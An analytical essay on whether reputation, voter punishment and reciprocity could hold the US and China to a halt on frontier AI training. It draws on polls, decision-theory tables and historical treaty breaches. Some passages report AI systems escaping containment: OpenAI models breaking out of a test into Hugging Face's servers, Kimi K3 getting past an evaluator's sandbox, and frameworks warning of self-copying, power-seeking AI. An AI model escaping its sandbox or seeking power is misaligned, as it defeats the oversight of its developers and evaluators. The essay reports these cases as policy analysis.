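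"Intelligence shows that the rival is still training" is a justification of this kind. It cites information the president learned after signing, which explains why a sensible leader would have joined the halt and would now leave it. It also appeals to national security and blames the rival, which the excuse in the experiments did not do.

A precise treaty might make the excuse harder to use. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the promise to stay out as applying only "at this time". If a treaty specified what evidence of cheating would allow a party to leave, and who had to confirm it, voters could more easily see that a president had left without meeting the conditions.

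The excuse was also stronger in the experiments than it would usually be in politics. Respondents read as fact that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the decision. When Levy and colleagues tested these separately in a follow-up survey, each reduced the penalty, the new information slightly more. Neither version included a claim that the president was wrong.

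It isn't obvious who could rebut the accusation if the evidence were secret. Members of the congressional intelligence committees might see it, but they could not lawfully publish it. The accused government would deny the charge whether or not it was guilty, so its denial would persuade few Americans. Allies with good intelligence of their own could disagree in public, at some risk to their relations with Washington. Treaty inspectors would be the most useful witnesses if they had visited the suspected site, but it might be a data centre they had never seen.

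Secrecy doesn't always protect a president's account, because officials can leak. Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* recounts that during the 2026 war, the president and senior officials insisted that Iran's military had been destroyed, while classified assessments had concluded that it kept considerable strength. But a leak may come too late to save an AI halt, because the excuse only has to last until training has resumed and the rival has responded.

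Voters also don't always support a president who says the country is in danger. The University of Maryland's *War with No Rally* (2026) lists past jumps in presidential approval during crises, including 26 points for Carter after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran and 39 points for George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Trump saw no such rise at the start of the Iran war. Still, resuming AI training burdens voters much less than a war does, so they might accept a weaker case for it.

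### Following the party leader

Partisanship could protect a leader who breaks a commitment or make the punishment worse. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) tested this during the 2016 presidential transition by having respondents read about an empty threat by Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him.

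Republicans and Democrats may both dislike empty threats, but they disagree about whether the United States should belong to international organisations. In a survey experiment from late 2018, one of four published together in 2024, 862 people read about an economic organisation that had disappointed the United States. Among them, 42 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats wanted to leave it. Overall support for leaving was 12 per cent when respondents read no reason to leave and 25 per cent when they read that membership had harmed American interests, for example by reducing national security.

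Two of the other experiments asked people in 2020 to choose between imaginary presidential candidates. Republicans were about 5 points more likely to choose a candidate who wanted to leave such organisations, while Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely to. In the fourth experiment, a candidate boasted of having taken the country out of several organisations, including NATO. Approval of the withdrawals rose by about 6 points, mostly among independents, when the candidate added that the organisations did not advance American interests. But on most measures, this reason's effect was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a nearly irrelevant one, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. Some people may be reassured just because the leader has a reason.

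These experiments are about leaving organisations, which states can usually do lawfully, so they are better evidence about permitted withdrawal from an AI halt than about an open breach. Nor is leaving always popular, since 65 per cent of respondents in 2020 preferred to remain in organisations that sometimes fell short.

A leader's decision to leave a treaty can also change what supporters think of it. In Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026), Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe an experiment on the Paris Agreement on climate change. In early January 2025, before Trump's second inauguration, they showed Americans expert predictions that the United States would probably leave, would probably stay, or might do either. People who read that it would probably leave expressed less support for the agreement, and the effect was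 particularly clear among Republicans.

Trump announced the withdrawal on 20 January. When Arias and Bassan-Nygate questioned some of the same people again over the following weeks, Republican support for the agreement had fallen by 9.3 points. Other events may have contributed to the drop, but it is consistent with the experiment's result. An audience cost calculated from opinion before an exit may therefore be too high, because some people who would have objected change their minds when their leader withdraws.

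In the same research, though, predictions of withdrawal did not noticeably change what Americans believed about climate change itself. If opinion on AI followed this pattern, a president's supporters might stop valuing the halt but remain as worried as before about losing control of AI. They could still object if the government resumed training without any safeguards.

Republicans may be more willing than Democrats to accept the United States leaving a halt. According to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Reckless Peacemaker?*, 80 per cent of Democrats but only 37 per cent of Republicans think that the country should follow the rules of international organisations. The share of Republicans who wanted the president to seek authorisation from Congress before military action abroad also fell from 77 to 50 per cent after Trump returned to power. A Democratic president who left a halt could expect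 more opposition from the party's own voters than a Republican president would.

### What the AI polls measure

Many Americans favour strict limits on AI, but their support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Most questions asked people to choose between two policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. Respondents preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. A president who left a treaty halt might therefore limit the political damage by adopting national safety standards instead.

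The institute describes partisan differences on these questions as negligible, but other questions do divide the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents two surveys of American adults from a probability-based panel, which usually represents the population better than a sample of volunteers. For the earlier survey, the center asked 1,330 people in February and March 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Overall, 65 per cent said "too little", including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans.

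Advocates of a halt have also commissioned polls. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that two-thirds of American adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Including the condition about safeguards probably raised the figure. The institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that about 60 per cent of the public supported the call. No pause followed. Majority support was evidently not enough to make leaders start a halt, and it may not be enough to make them maintain one.

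A University of Maryland survey, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came closer to testing the argument for racing. The White House had recently said that regulation would impede American dominance in AI. Respondents had some sympathy for the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI at home. A bipartisan majority also supported a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents had read in the questionnaire from the university's Program for Public Consultation (2025) that some AI programs had broken regulations without being instructed to, which may have made them more cautious than other voters.

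These results do not show whether Americans would want to keep a halt while China continued training. Pollsters could test this by asking, "If the United States had agreed to stop training advanced AI and China secretly continued, should the United States keep its halt or resume training?" People who favour a halt in general might well choose to resume.

People can fear AI and still support its use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support these uses. This is a correlation, and the survey did not ask about training AI systems. One possible explanation is that people who think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous also want their own country to have it.

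Even if a clear majority of voters wants to keep a halt, they may not punish a president who leaves it. To do so, they would also have to reject the president's excuse and care enough to change their vote. Suppose that 63 out of 100 voters favour a halt, but 40 of those 63 believe the president's claim that the rival cheated. If only 6 of the remaining 23 would change their vote because the president left, leaving loses the president 6 votes. If 8 other voters would have deserted a president who stayed in, the president ends up with 2 more votes by leaving than by staying.

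### An experiment on breaking an AI treaty

There appears to be no published experiment on how people react when their own government breaks an AI treaty. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a related survey experiment on how people want AI to be regulated. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about how risky and unpredictable they considered AI, and whether their country should cooperate with others even if that meant giving up some sovereignty.

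A test of audience costs could begin in the same way, by asking people about loss of control and about the rival. A few weeks later, the same people would read that evaluators had found a danger sign and that the United States had stopped frontier training. Half would read that the president had promised the halt in a treaty with China, and the other half that the president had stopped without promising anything. They would then read that the president had either resumed training or continued the halt.

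Some respondents would read no explanation for the decision. Others would read that secret intelligence showed China was still training. In further versions, treaty inspectors would either confirm this claim or say they had found no evidence for it. Respondents would then say whether they approved of the president and whether they would vote to re-elect the president.

Among people who read that the president had resumed training, the drop in approval caused by the treaty would measure how much the public punishes breaking the promise. Approval of a president who continued the halt despite Chinese cheating would show how much support is lost by keeping it. The versions with inspectors would show how much an independent witness weakens or strengthens the excuse.

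To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point drop, about the size Chaudoin found among protectionists, such an experiment would need roughly 1,100 people in each of the two groups compared. Running it in China as well would be harder, because Chinese respondents might not feel free to criticise their leaders, but it would give some evidence about whether the Chinese public sees a broken promise of restraint differently.

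### Punishment for staying in

Until there is such an experiment, Chaudoin's results can illustrate how the public mood might affect a leader's decision. Suppose that, with no treaty, 30 per cent of people who mainly feared losing control of AI would approve of resuming training, as would 90 per cent of those who mainly feared the rival and 60 per cent of those without a firm view. Suppose also that breaking a treaty lowers approval by 5 points in the first group, 6 in the second and 14 in the third, close to the drops in the trade experiment.

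| Public mood | Mainly fear loss of control | Mainly fear the rival | No firm view | Approval of resuming without a treaty | Approval of resuming in breach of a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the danger sign | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| After reports of cheating | 20% | 65% | 15% | 73.5% | 66.5% |

The treaty lowers approval by about 7 points in both cases. But the reports of cheating raise approval of the breach from 53 to 67 per cent, because more people want training to resume. If the danger sign alarmed the public more than the rival did, a president who left the halt would lose approval for both the policy and the broken promise.

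A president who kept to a halt in AI development while the public believed that China was racing ahead could look weak, as Carter did during the hostage crisis, and might lose more support than by abandoning it. Evidence of AI's dangers would therefore compete with evidence of cheating for public attention, and a president who wanted to leave could release intelligence about China while saying little about the risks of American AI.

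## The argument that survival overrides reputation, premise by premise

A president who believed that the country's survival was at stake might accept a few points' loss of approval without much thought, and care even less what other governments said. This is the main reason to doubt that reputation, reciprocity or audience costs could hold a state to an AI halt. The argument has three premises:

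1. Leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would end their state's existence or independence.
2. Reneging improves the state's chance of survival.
3. The costs of reneging are limited, and only a state that survives has to pay them.

The conclusion is that these costs cannot restrain a government that fears losing the race. This doesn't quite follow, because the premises leave out how much safer a state becomes by reneging. If the gain in safety is small, the costs could still outweigh it.

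### How much safer reneging has to make the state

Suppose a government values its state's survival at 100 and puts the three costs together at 5. Let x be the risk of national ruin if it complies with the halt, and y the risk if it reneges. Neither risk is zero, because ruin could come from a rival that controls a superintelligence or from an AI system that nobody controls. The 5 covers only what a surviving state would lose, such as good terms in later treaties. If other states' reactions to the breach make ruin more likely, y includes that added risk.

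The expected loss from complying is 100x. The expected loss from reneging is 100y, plus 5 in the cases where the state survives. The government therefore complies when

100x ≤ 100y + 5(1 − y)

At y = 0.08, reneging costs 8 + 4.6 = 12.6.

| Risk if it complies (x) | Risk if it reneges (y) | Loss from complying | Loss from reneging, ignoring the costs | Loss from reneging, with the costs | Decision |
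|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 10 | 8 | 12.6 | Complies because of the costs |
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 30 | 8 | 12.6 | Reneges despite the costs |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 30 | 35 | 38.25 | Complies, with or without the costs |

If y is 0.08, the costs change the decision only when x is between 0.08 and 0.126. Below 0.08, the state is safer inside the treaty anyway, and above 0.126, the government leaves despite the costs.

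It matters little that only states that survive suffer the penalty for reneging. This lowers the expected penalty from 5 to 4.6, and would halve it only if reneging carried a 50 per cent risk of ruin. The penalty has little influence because 5 is small compared with the 100 assigned to survival. If leaders valued survival at 1,000, the band would run only from 0.08 to 0.0846, and if they refused to trade survival against anything else, there would be no band. But most governments do make such trades, since they spend less on defence than they could and accept some extra danger for the sake of schools, pensions or lower taxes.

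Nobody can estimate these risks to within five percentage points. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, a range twice as wide as the five-point band. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such figures is making "a wild guess". A government whose estimate was close to the band might comply or renege depending on which adviser it had heard from most recently.

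### Do leaders believe that losing would end the state?

American leaders mostly talk about winning. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is subtitled *Winning the Race* and compares the AI race to the space race. Losing the race to the Moon would have embarrassed the United States, but few Americans can have thought they would lose their independence.

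Vice President JD Vance has come closer to the first premise. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This is a fear about losing independence, and Douthat's question described almost exactly the situation a conditional halt is meant for. But Vance phrased the fear as a question and didn't say how likely he thought it was.

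American commentary often conflates the fear of losing dominance with the fear of not surviving. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) predicted that a decisive Chinese lead would make America's economic and military dominance "evaporate", and added that some people think Western liberal democracy could end too. Most countries survive without dominating anyone. A leader who expected only to lose first place should value that outcome well above zero, and so would gain less by reneging.

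Leaders' actions are some check on what they say. In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would approve licences to export Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* recounts that Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". A government convinced that a Chinese superintelligence would end American independence would hardly have let China buy the hardware to train one. Washington has since moved the other way, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on US-China relations in November. An opinion article in The Western Journal, a conservative American outlet, goes further, arguing that neither the White House nor China's Politburo believes in superintelligence at all. The chip exports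 fit that view, but they also fit a belief that superintelligence is possible and still some years away.

Chinese official texts do talk about survival, but mostly in connection with AI that escapes human control. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this back to a safety framework released in September 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to the framework, future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later, an expanded version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said a new principle in the framework was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

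In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, made the point more forcefully, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan, an American scholar of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger notes, though, that the article does not call for slowing down and that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst".

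Chinese outlets write about competition in a different tone. A commentary on Qiushi's website, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), takes its title from Xi's remark that AI is a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. It urges China to master core technologies to "win the initiative" in a new industrial revolution. This resembles Trump's language and doesn't suggest that second place would be fatal.

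The nearest Chinese equivalent to Vance's remark comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In September 2026 he wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, as AsiaOne reported. This danger does come from a rival's AI, but it is a damaging cyberattack, which a state can survive.

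Chen may also have been thinking of the regime rather than the state. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the same essay named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise describes China's part in the AI race as inseparable from the need to keep the Party in control. An opinion column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argues that Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue machines.

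For Party leaders, losing power might count as ruin even if China remained independent. An American system that could defeat censorship or help organise an opposition would then look ruinous long before it threatened the country. This makes the first premise more plausible for Beijing than the public statements about competition suggest. The fear of losing power also raises y, because the same leaders would have strong reason to fear a Chinese system that escaped the Party's control.

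The belief has to be fairly strong, as well as sincere, before it overrides the costs of reneging. Suppose a president sees a 20 per cent chance that China is cheating, a 30 per cent chance that the cheating would produce superintelligence before anyone could respond, and a 50 per cent chance that China would use it to end American independence. The risk from complying is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. With costs of 5, the president should stay in the treaty even if reneging removed the danger completely.

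A government might also claim that its survival is at stake without believing it. National survival is about the most respectable reason for breaking a promise, and a government that wanted a commercial or military advantage could easily use it as a pretext. Since its real estimate of x would be low, the penalties for breaking the treaty could still deter it, unless it expected other governments and its own voters to believe the claim. A government that was truly afraid would probably also show it by taking expensive steps, such as cutting off chip sales and hardening its power grid.

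None of these statements comes from a leader who had just seen a danger sign and then a report of cheating. The *Qiushi* article suggests that officials can start to sound more alarmed, and their private beliefs may change faster. So far, both governments talk a good deal about winning, and Chinese texts include warnings that AI could threaten humanity, but it is hard to find a clear claim by either leader that the other's superintelligence would end his state.

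### Would reneging make the state safer?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, rejects the second premise outright. It gives its reasons in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody is close to being able to make a superintelligence do what its makers want, and that whoever builds one will kill everyone, including themselves. A government that understood this would gain nothing by building one first. It would want a treaty, and would want to help enforce it, "out of fear for their own lives".

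MIRI suggests that people who expect states to defect are imagining different odds, perhaps a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It accepts that some government might be reckless enough to take that bet, but thinks the real odds are nothing like this and that y is close to 1.

The argument is especially strong for a conditional halt, because a government that resumed training would be returning to the activity that had produced the danger sign. Reports that a rival was cheating would not make that government's own models any safer.

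But MIRI's conclusion depends heavily on disaster being nearly certain, and many people who take the danger seriously think it is much less likely. ABC News reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic gave a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. That figure is much closer to the risk MIRI says a reckless state might take than to MIRI's own estimate. A government that accepted it and thought waiting carried a 30 per cent chance of losing its independence might well resume training.

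MIRI compares such a government to North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because it understands that nobody would win a nuclear war. The comparison may be less reassuring than MIRI intends. North Korea could build its weapons without setting them off, and having them arguably made it safer. If MIRI is right, building a superintelligence is fatal in itself, but a government reasoning from nuclear weapons might miss that difference.

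Leaders might also doubt the warning itself. The tests are immature, and a danger sign in one company's model may be weak evidence about another model trained differently. Officials who had always opposed the treaty would probably tell the president that the evaluators were too cautious, and the companies that would gain most from resuming would have their own experts. After months without a disaster, the original finding would be easy to discount.

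Or they might believe the warning but think it applied mainly to the other side. Chinese commentators have already argued along these lines. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Afterwards, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), an article on *Qiushi*'s website, described loss of control as a risk that more and more people consider real. It blamed the American preference for letting the market lead, and said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. Yu Yongjie's *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* (2026), a commentary from the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily, attributed Western fears of AI to governments that cannot control their companies. It contrasted those governments with a Chinese state that would correct any force that endangered the public.

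Americans could find evidence for the opposite view. AsiaOne reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the sandbox (a sealed test environment) in August 2026 while the British AI Security Institute was examining it there. Each government could therefore point to a real failure by the other's developers and persuade itself that finishing first was safest.

An example shows how much depends on this judgement. Suppose two governments each see a 50 per cent chance that their rival is secretly training. Both think that a rival training alone would have a 20 per cent chance of conquering them and a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be just as ruinous for them. For both, x is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. They differ only in how dangerous they think their own training would be.

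| | Trusts the warning | Thinks its own programme is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of ruin if both sides train | 40% | 20% |
| Risk of ruin if only this government trains | 20% | 2% |
| Overall risk if it reneges (y) | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Expected loss from reneging, with costs of 5 | 33.5 | 15.5 |
| Expected loss from complying | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | Complies | Reneges |

The two governments fear the rival equally. The one that trusts the warning would comply even if breaking the treaty did not hurt its reputation, and the other would leave despite the damage.

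The heads of American AI companies have faced a smaller version of this choice. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's work and wrote that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness". This somewhat supports MIRI's argument, since two people with unusually good information chose caution despite a rival. But a company can reverse a voluntary slowdown at any time, and neither man was deciding whether to leave a country defenceless.

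Even if MIRI is right about the danger, a government cannot make itself safe by complying if it has reason to think its rival is cheating. Suppose it sees an even chance that the rival is building a superintelligence, and a 90 per cent chance that the superintelligence, if built, would kill everyone. The government then faces a 45 per cent risk of that outcome even while it complies. Joining the race would only increase the risk, so it has no reason to renege, but it has a very strong reason to stop the rival by other means.

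### Sabotage as a reason to comply

MIRI draws this conclusion itself. It thinks states that join a ban should say clearly that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and that they may have to use military force against a state that persists. It cites as a precedent the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States was at war with it the following year.

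Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on the same idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that makes a bid for superintelligence may have the others at its mercy if it keeps control of the technology, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a motive to wreck the project either way, and could try spying and covert sabotage before cyberattacks or bombing. A state that expects this has less to gain from racing. The three think this already roughly describes relations between the AI powers.

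Critics doubt that the threat would work as well as the nuclear one. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, questions the nuclear analogy and warns that attacks meant to stop an AI project could escalate. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that governments may not be able to tell how close a rival is. Spies who watch for large data centres could miss an advance from better algorithms, or mistake ordinary commercial work for a bid for dominance.

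The earlier numbers can be used to estimate how reliable sabotage would have to be. Suppose the government that puts x at 0.30 and y at 0.08 faces a rival that would respond to a breach with an attack. A successful attack would put the government back where it would have been inside the treaty, and any attack would add two percentage points to the risk of ruin through escalation. If the attack has a 50 per cent chance of success, reneging carries a 21 per cent risk and an expected loss of about 25, so the government still leaves. If the chance of success is 80 per cent, the risk rises to 27.6 per cent and the expected loss to about 31, so the government stays. Without the costs of 5 it would have left here too, so a credible threat of sabotage can make reputation matter to a government that would otherwise have ignored it.

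The option can also encourage compliance, because a government that believed it could disable its rival's data centres would be in less danger while it complied. If this lowered x from 0.30 to 0.12, the costs alone would be enough to keep that government in the treaty.

Sabotage is a poor defence against a programme that nobody has found, so it discourages open breaches more than secret ones, and may encourage a cheat to hide its work better. A rival with bad intelligence might also attack a state that had kept its halt, and a state that expected this would see less point in complying. Between two nuclear powers, such a mistake could be as dangerous as the race itself.

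### Allies, chips and trade as means of survival

Some of the losses from reneging would come during the race and affect who won it, though the third premise assumes that they come after the danger has passed. Nvidia designs the chips that most American laboratories rely on, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. China makes more of its own chips, but its manufacturers still want foreign equipment, and its economy depends on export markets. If these partners reacted to a broken treaty by withholding supplies, the government that had reneged would be not only poorer but also less likely to survive, so the loss would belong in y.

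In the original example, reneging carried a risk of 0.08. Suppose a government realises that reneging would lose it enough chips, intelligence and military help to raise the risk to 0.20. The total loss from reneging is then 20 + 4 = 24 instead of 12.6, so the government complies as long as x is below 0.24. It values survival as much as before, but now recognises that its survival depends partly on other countries.

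How well this works depends on how long the race lasts. Chips already in data centres keep running after a supplier stops deliveries, so an embargo would do little to stop a breakout that took six months, but it could cripple one that took several years. Leaders who expect a very fast race therefore have more reason to accept the third premise than those who expect a slow one.

The damage from a breach also depends on whether the partners would act. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all rely on American protection, so they seem very unlikely to cut off the United States over an accusation they could not check. Some allies might even prefer an American breach to a Chinese superintelligence. They would be more likely to hold back smaller favours, such as sites for new data centres. China has fewer close allies to lose, but foreign governments that already restrict its access to chip-making tools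 could easily tighten those restrictions. The partners' reactions would therefore probably hurt China more than the United States, although China could retaliate by limiting exports of the rare earths that other countries' industries need.

Several things could widen the band in which the costs change a state's decision. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Expected loss from reneging | Values of x for which the costs decide |
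|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12.6 | 0.08 to 0.126 |
| The three costs total 20 instead of 5 | 26.4 | 0.08 to 0.264 |
| "Ruin" leaves the state with 60 of its 100 | 7.8 | 0.08 to 0.195 |
| Foreign reactions raise y from 0.08 to 0.20 | 24.0 | 0.08 to 0.24 |

In the third row, the band is wider even though the loss is smaller, because complying is also less dangerous. This row fits a leader who expects a victorious rival to dictate terms on trade and security but let the country survive. Vance's remark describes a much worse outcome, and the first row fits a leader who takes it literally.

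None of these changes alone would keep a government in the treaty if it put x at 0.30. Costs of 20 and a y of 0.20 together would, because reneging would then cost 36. A state is most likely to face both if it depends heavily on other treaty members and those members have seen no convincing evidence that its rival cheated.

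## Cases in which governments believed survival was at stake

No government has yet had to decide whether to abandon an AI halt, but governments that believed, or at least said, they were in mortal danger have had to decide whether to keep other promises about weapons and war. Germany broke its promise to respect Belgium's neutrality in 1914, but it was defeated in the Second World War without using its poison gas against enemy armies. The Soviet Union ended an informal pause in nuclear testing and secretly broke a ban on biological weapons. In 2025, five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they would leave the convention on landmines.

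### Germany's invasion of Belgium, 1914

In 1839 Prussia, Britain, France, Austria and Russia guaranteed Belgium's neutrality by treaty, and the German Empire inherited Prussia's promise. The German war plan required breaking that promise. If Germany had to fight on two fronts, the army planned to defeat France within weeks, before Russia could bring up its much larger forces, and the quickest way into France ran through Belgium. German troops crossed the Belgian border on the morning of 4 August 1914.

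That afternoon the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the German parliament that "we are now in a state of necessity, and necessity knows no law". He admitted that the invasion broke international law. France had promised to respect Belgium's neutrality as long as Germany did, but he claimed to know that French forces stood ready to invade. He explained that "France could wait, but we could not wait" (The Spectator, 1914).

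This is close to the position of the suspicious government in the AI example, and the suspicion was wrong. General Joseph Joffre, the French commander, had asked in 1912 for permission to advance through Belgium at the start of a war. His government refused, mainly because it needed British help and feared losing it. French leaders had as much reason to fear for their country as German leaders did, but they thought its survival depended on Britain, which cared about Belgium.

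The German fear was probably sincere. *The illusion of limited war* (Jarausch, 2012) describes Bethmann Hollweg's policy that July as a calculated risk, taken partly out of fear of Russia's growing power. Russia was due to finish a large army expansion by 1917, and German generals thought they could still win a war in 1914 but perhaps not later. Germany had also helped to create its own emergency by declaring war on Russia and France in the previous three days, and its general staff had stopped updating its plan for a war in the east alone.

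German leaders did talk about the consequences of breaking their word. Historic Dunkeld's *What is the Scrap of paper?* reproduces the report by the British ambassador, Sir Edward Goschen, on his last interviews in Berlin. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told him that a quick advance through Belgium was a matter of life and death for Germany. Goschen told the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, that keeping its promise was likewise a matter of life and death for Britain's honour. Bethmann Hollweg asked whether London had thought about the consequences of keeping it.

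In the same conversation, according to Goschen, the chancellor complained that Britain was going to war "just for a scrap of paper". Patton (2016) points out that Goschen was summarising, so the phrase may be the ambassador's own. In a wartime interview, reprinted in *The Scrap of Paper, 4 August 1914*, Bethmann Hollweg said he had meant that Britain was fighting for its own interests, and that the Belgian treaty counted for no more than a scrap of paper among its motives.

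He was partly right. In late July the British cabinet had told the king that its response to an invasion of Belgium would be a matter of policy rather than legal obligation. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, wanted to support France regardless of Belgium, and on 2 August the cabinet promised to protect the French coast from the German navy. But many ministers opposed entering the war until Germany threatened Belgium, and only two finally resigned over the decision to fight. If German troops had stayed out of Belgium, the government might well have split, and Britain might have entered weeks later or under another prime minister. The breach probably did more to determine when Britain entered the war, and how united it was, than whether it entered.

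The German government had foreseen this consequence and tried to limit it. The German politician Karl Helfferich, in his partisan history *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, stressed that Germany had offered not to attack France's northern coast if Britain stayed neutral. When the offer failed, the army went ahead because it expected to beat France before Britain's small army could make much difference. A government that expected to reach superintelligence before anyone could respond would reason the same way. In 1914 the German expectation proved wrong within about five weeks, when the French and British stopped the German advance on the Marne. Germany then had to fight the British Empire for four years under a naval blockade.

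The breach also gave Germany's enemies an argument they used throughout the war. In a September 1914 speech (reproduced on The Lonsdale Battalion's website), the British minister David Lloyd George answered Jagow's claim that rapid action was Germany's great asset by saying that "honest dealing" was a greater one. It is hard to say how much this argument helped them raise soldiers or loans, since German conduct in occupied Belgium and submarine attacks on shipping also turned neutral opinion against Germany.

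### Poison gas in the Second World War

Britain and Germany entered the Second World War bound by the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas in war. Britain had reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. Neither used gas against the other's forces, although both had large stocks by the end of the war and each at some point believed it was in danger of being destroyed.

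British leaders were prepared to break the promise in an emergency. In April 1940, according to The Herald, staff officers were already asking whether a policy of using gas only in retaliation would last "when the gloves are really off". After the evacuation from Dunkirk that June, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches, and Churchill agreed that Britain need not wait for the Germans to use it first. Harris and Paxman describe these plans in *Churchill's plans 'to drench Germany with poison gas' and anthrax* (2011). By late September, however, Churchill's instruction was "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply" (quoted in Chiefs of Staff Committee, *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation*, 1940). The Germans never landed, so nobody knows whether he would have used gas first.

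Churchill returned to the subject on 6 July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and he expected rockets to follow. He wrote to his military advisers that he would not use gas unless it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. He wanted the matter "studied in cold blood by sensible people", and he dismissed moral objections as absurd. According to Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013), the planners replied entirely on military grounds. They expected gas to slow the Allied armies in France and provoke German gas attacks on British cities, but not to decide the war.

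Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Moral aversion therefore had some influence on him, if only because he expected the churches to object. But the military's objections seem to have mattered more. The planners feared German retaliation, and they saw gas as an awkward weapon for an attacking army, which would have to advance through ground it had poisoned. If the planners had thought that gas would end the war in a month, fear of retaliation might not have stopped them.

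Germany's restraint is more surprising. It had produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not possess, and by early 1945 its leaders faced the end of their state and probably their own deaths. Moral aversion cannot explain this restraint, since the regime was murdering Jews with gas in extermination camps. Lewis concludes that the Nazis used gas on people who could not hit back, but not on the battlefield, where they feared retaliation. Churchill gave the same explanation in his minute of July 1944.

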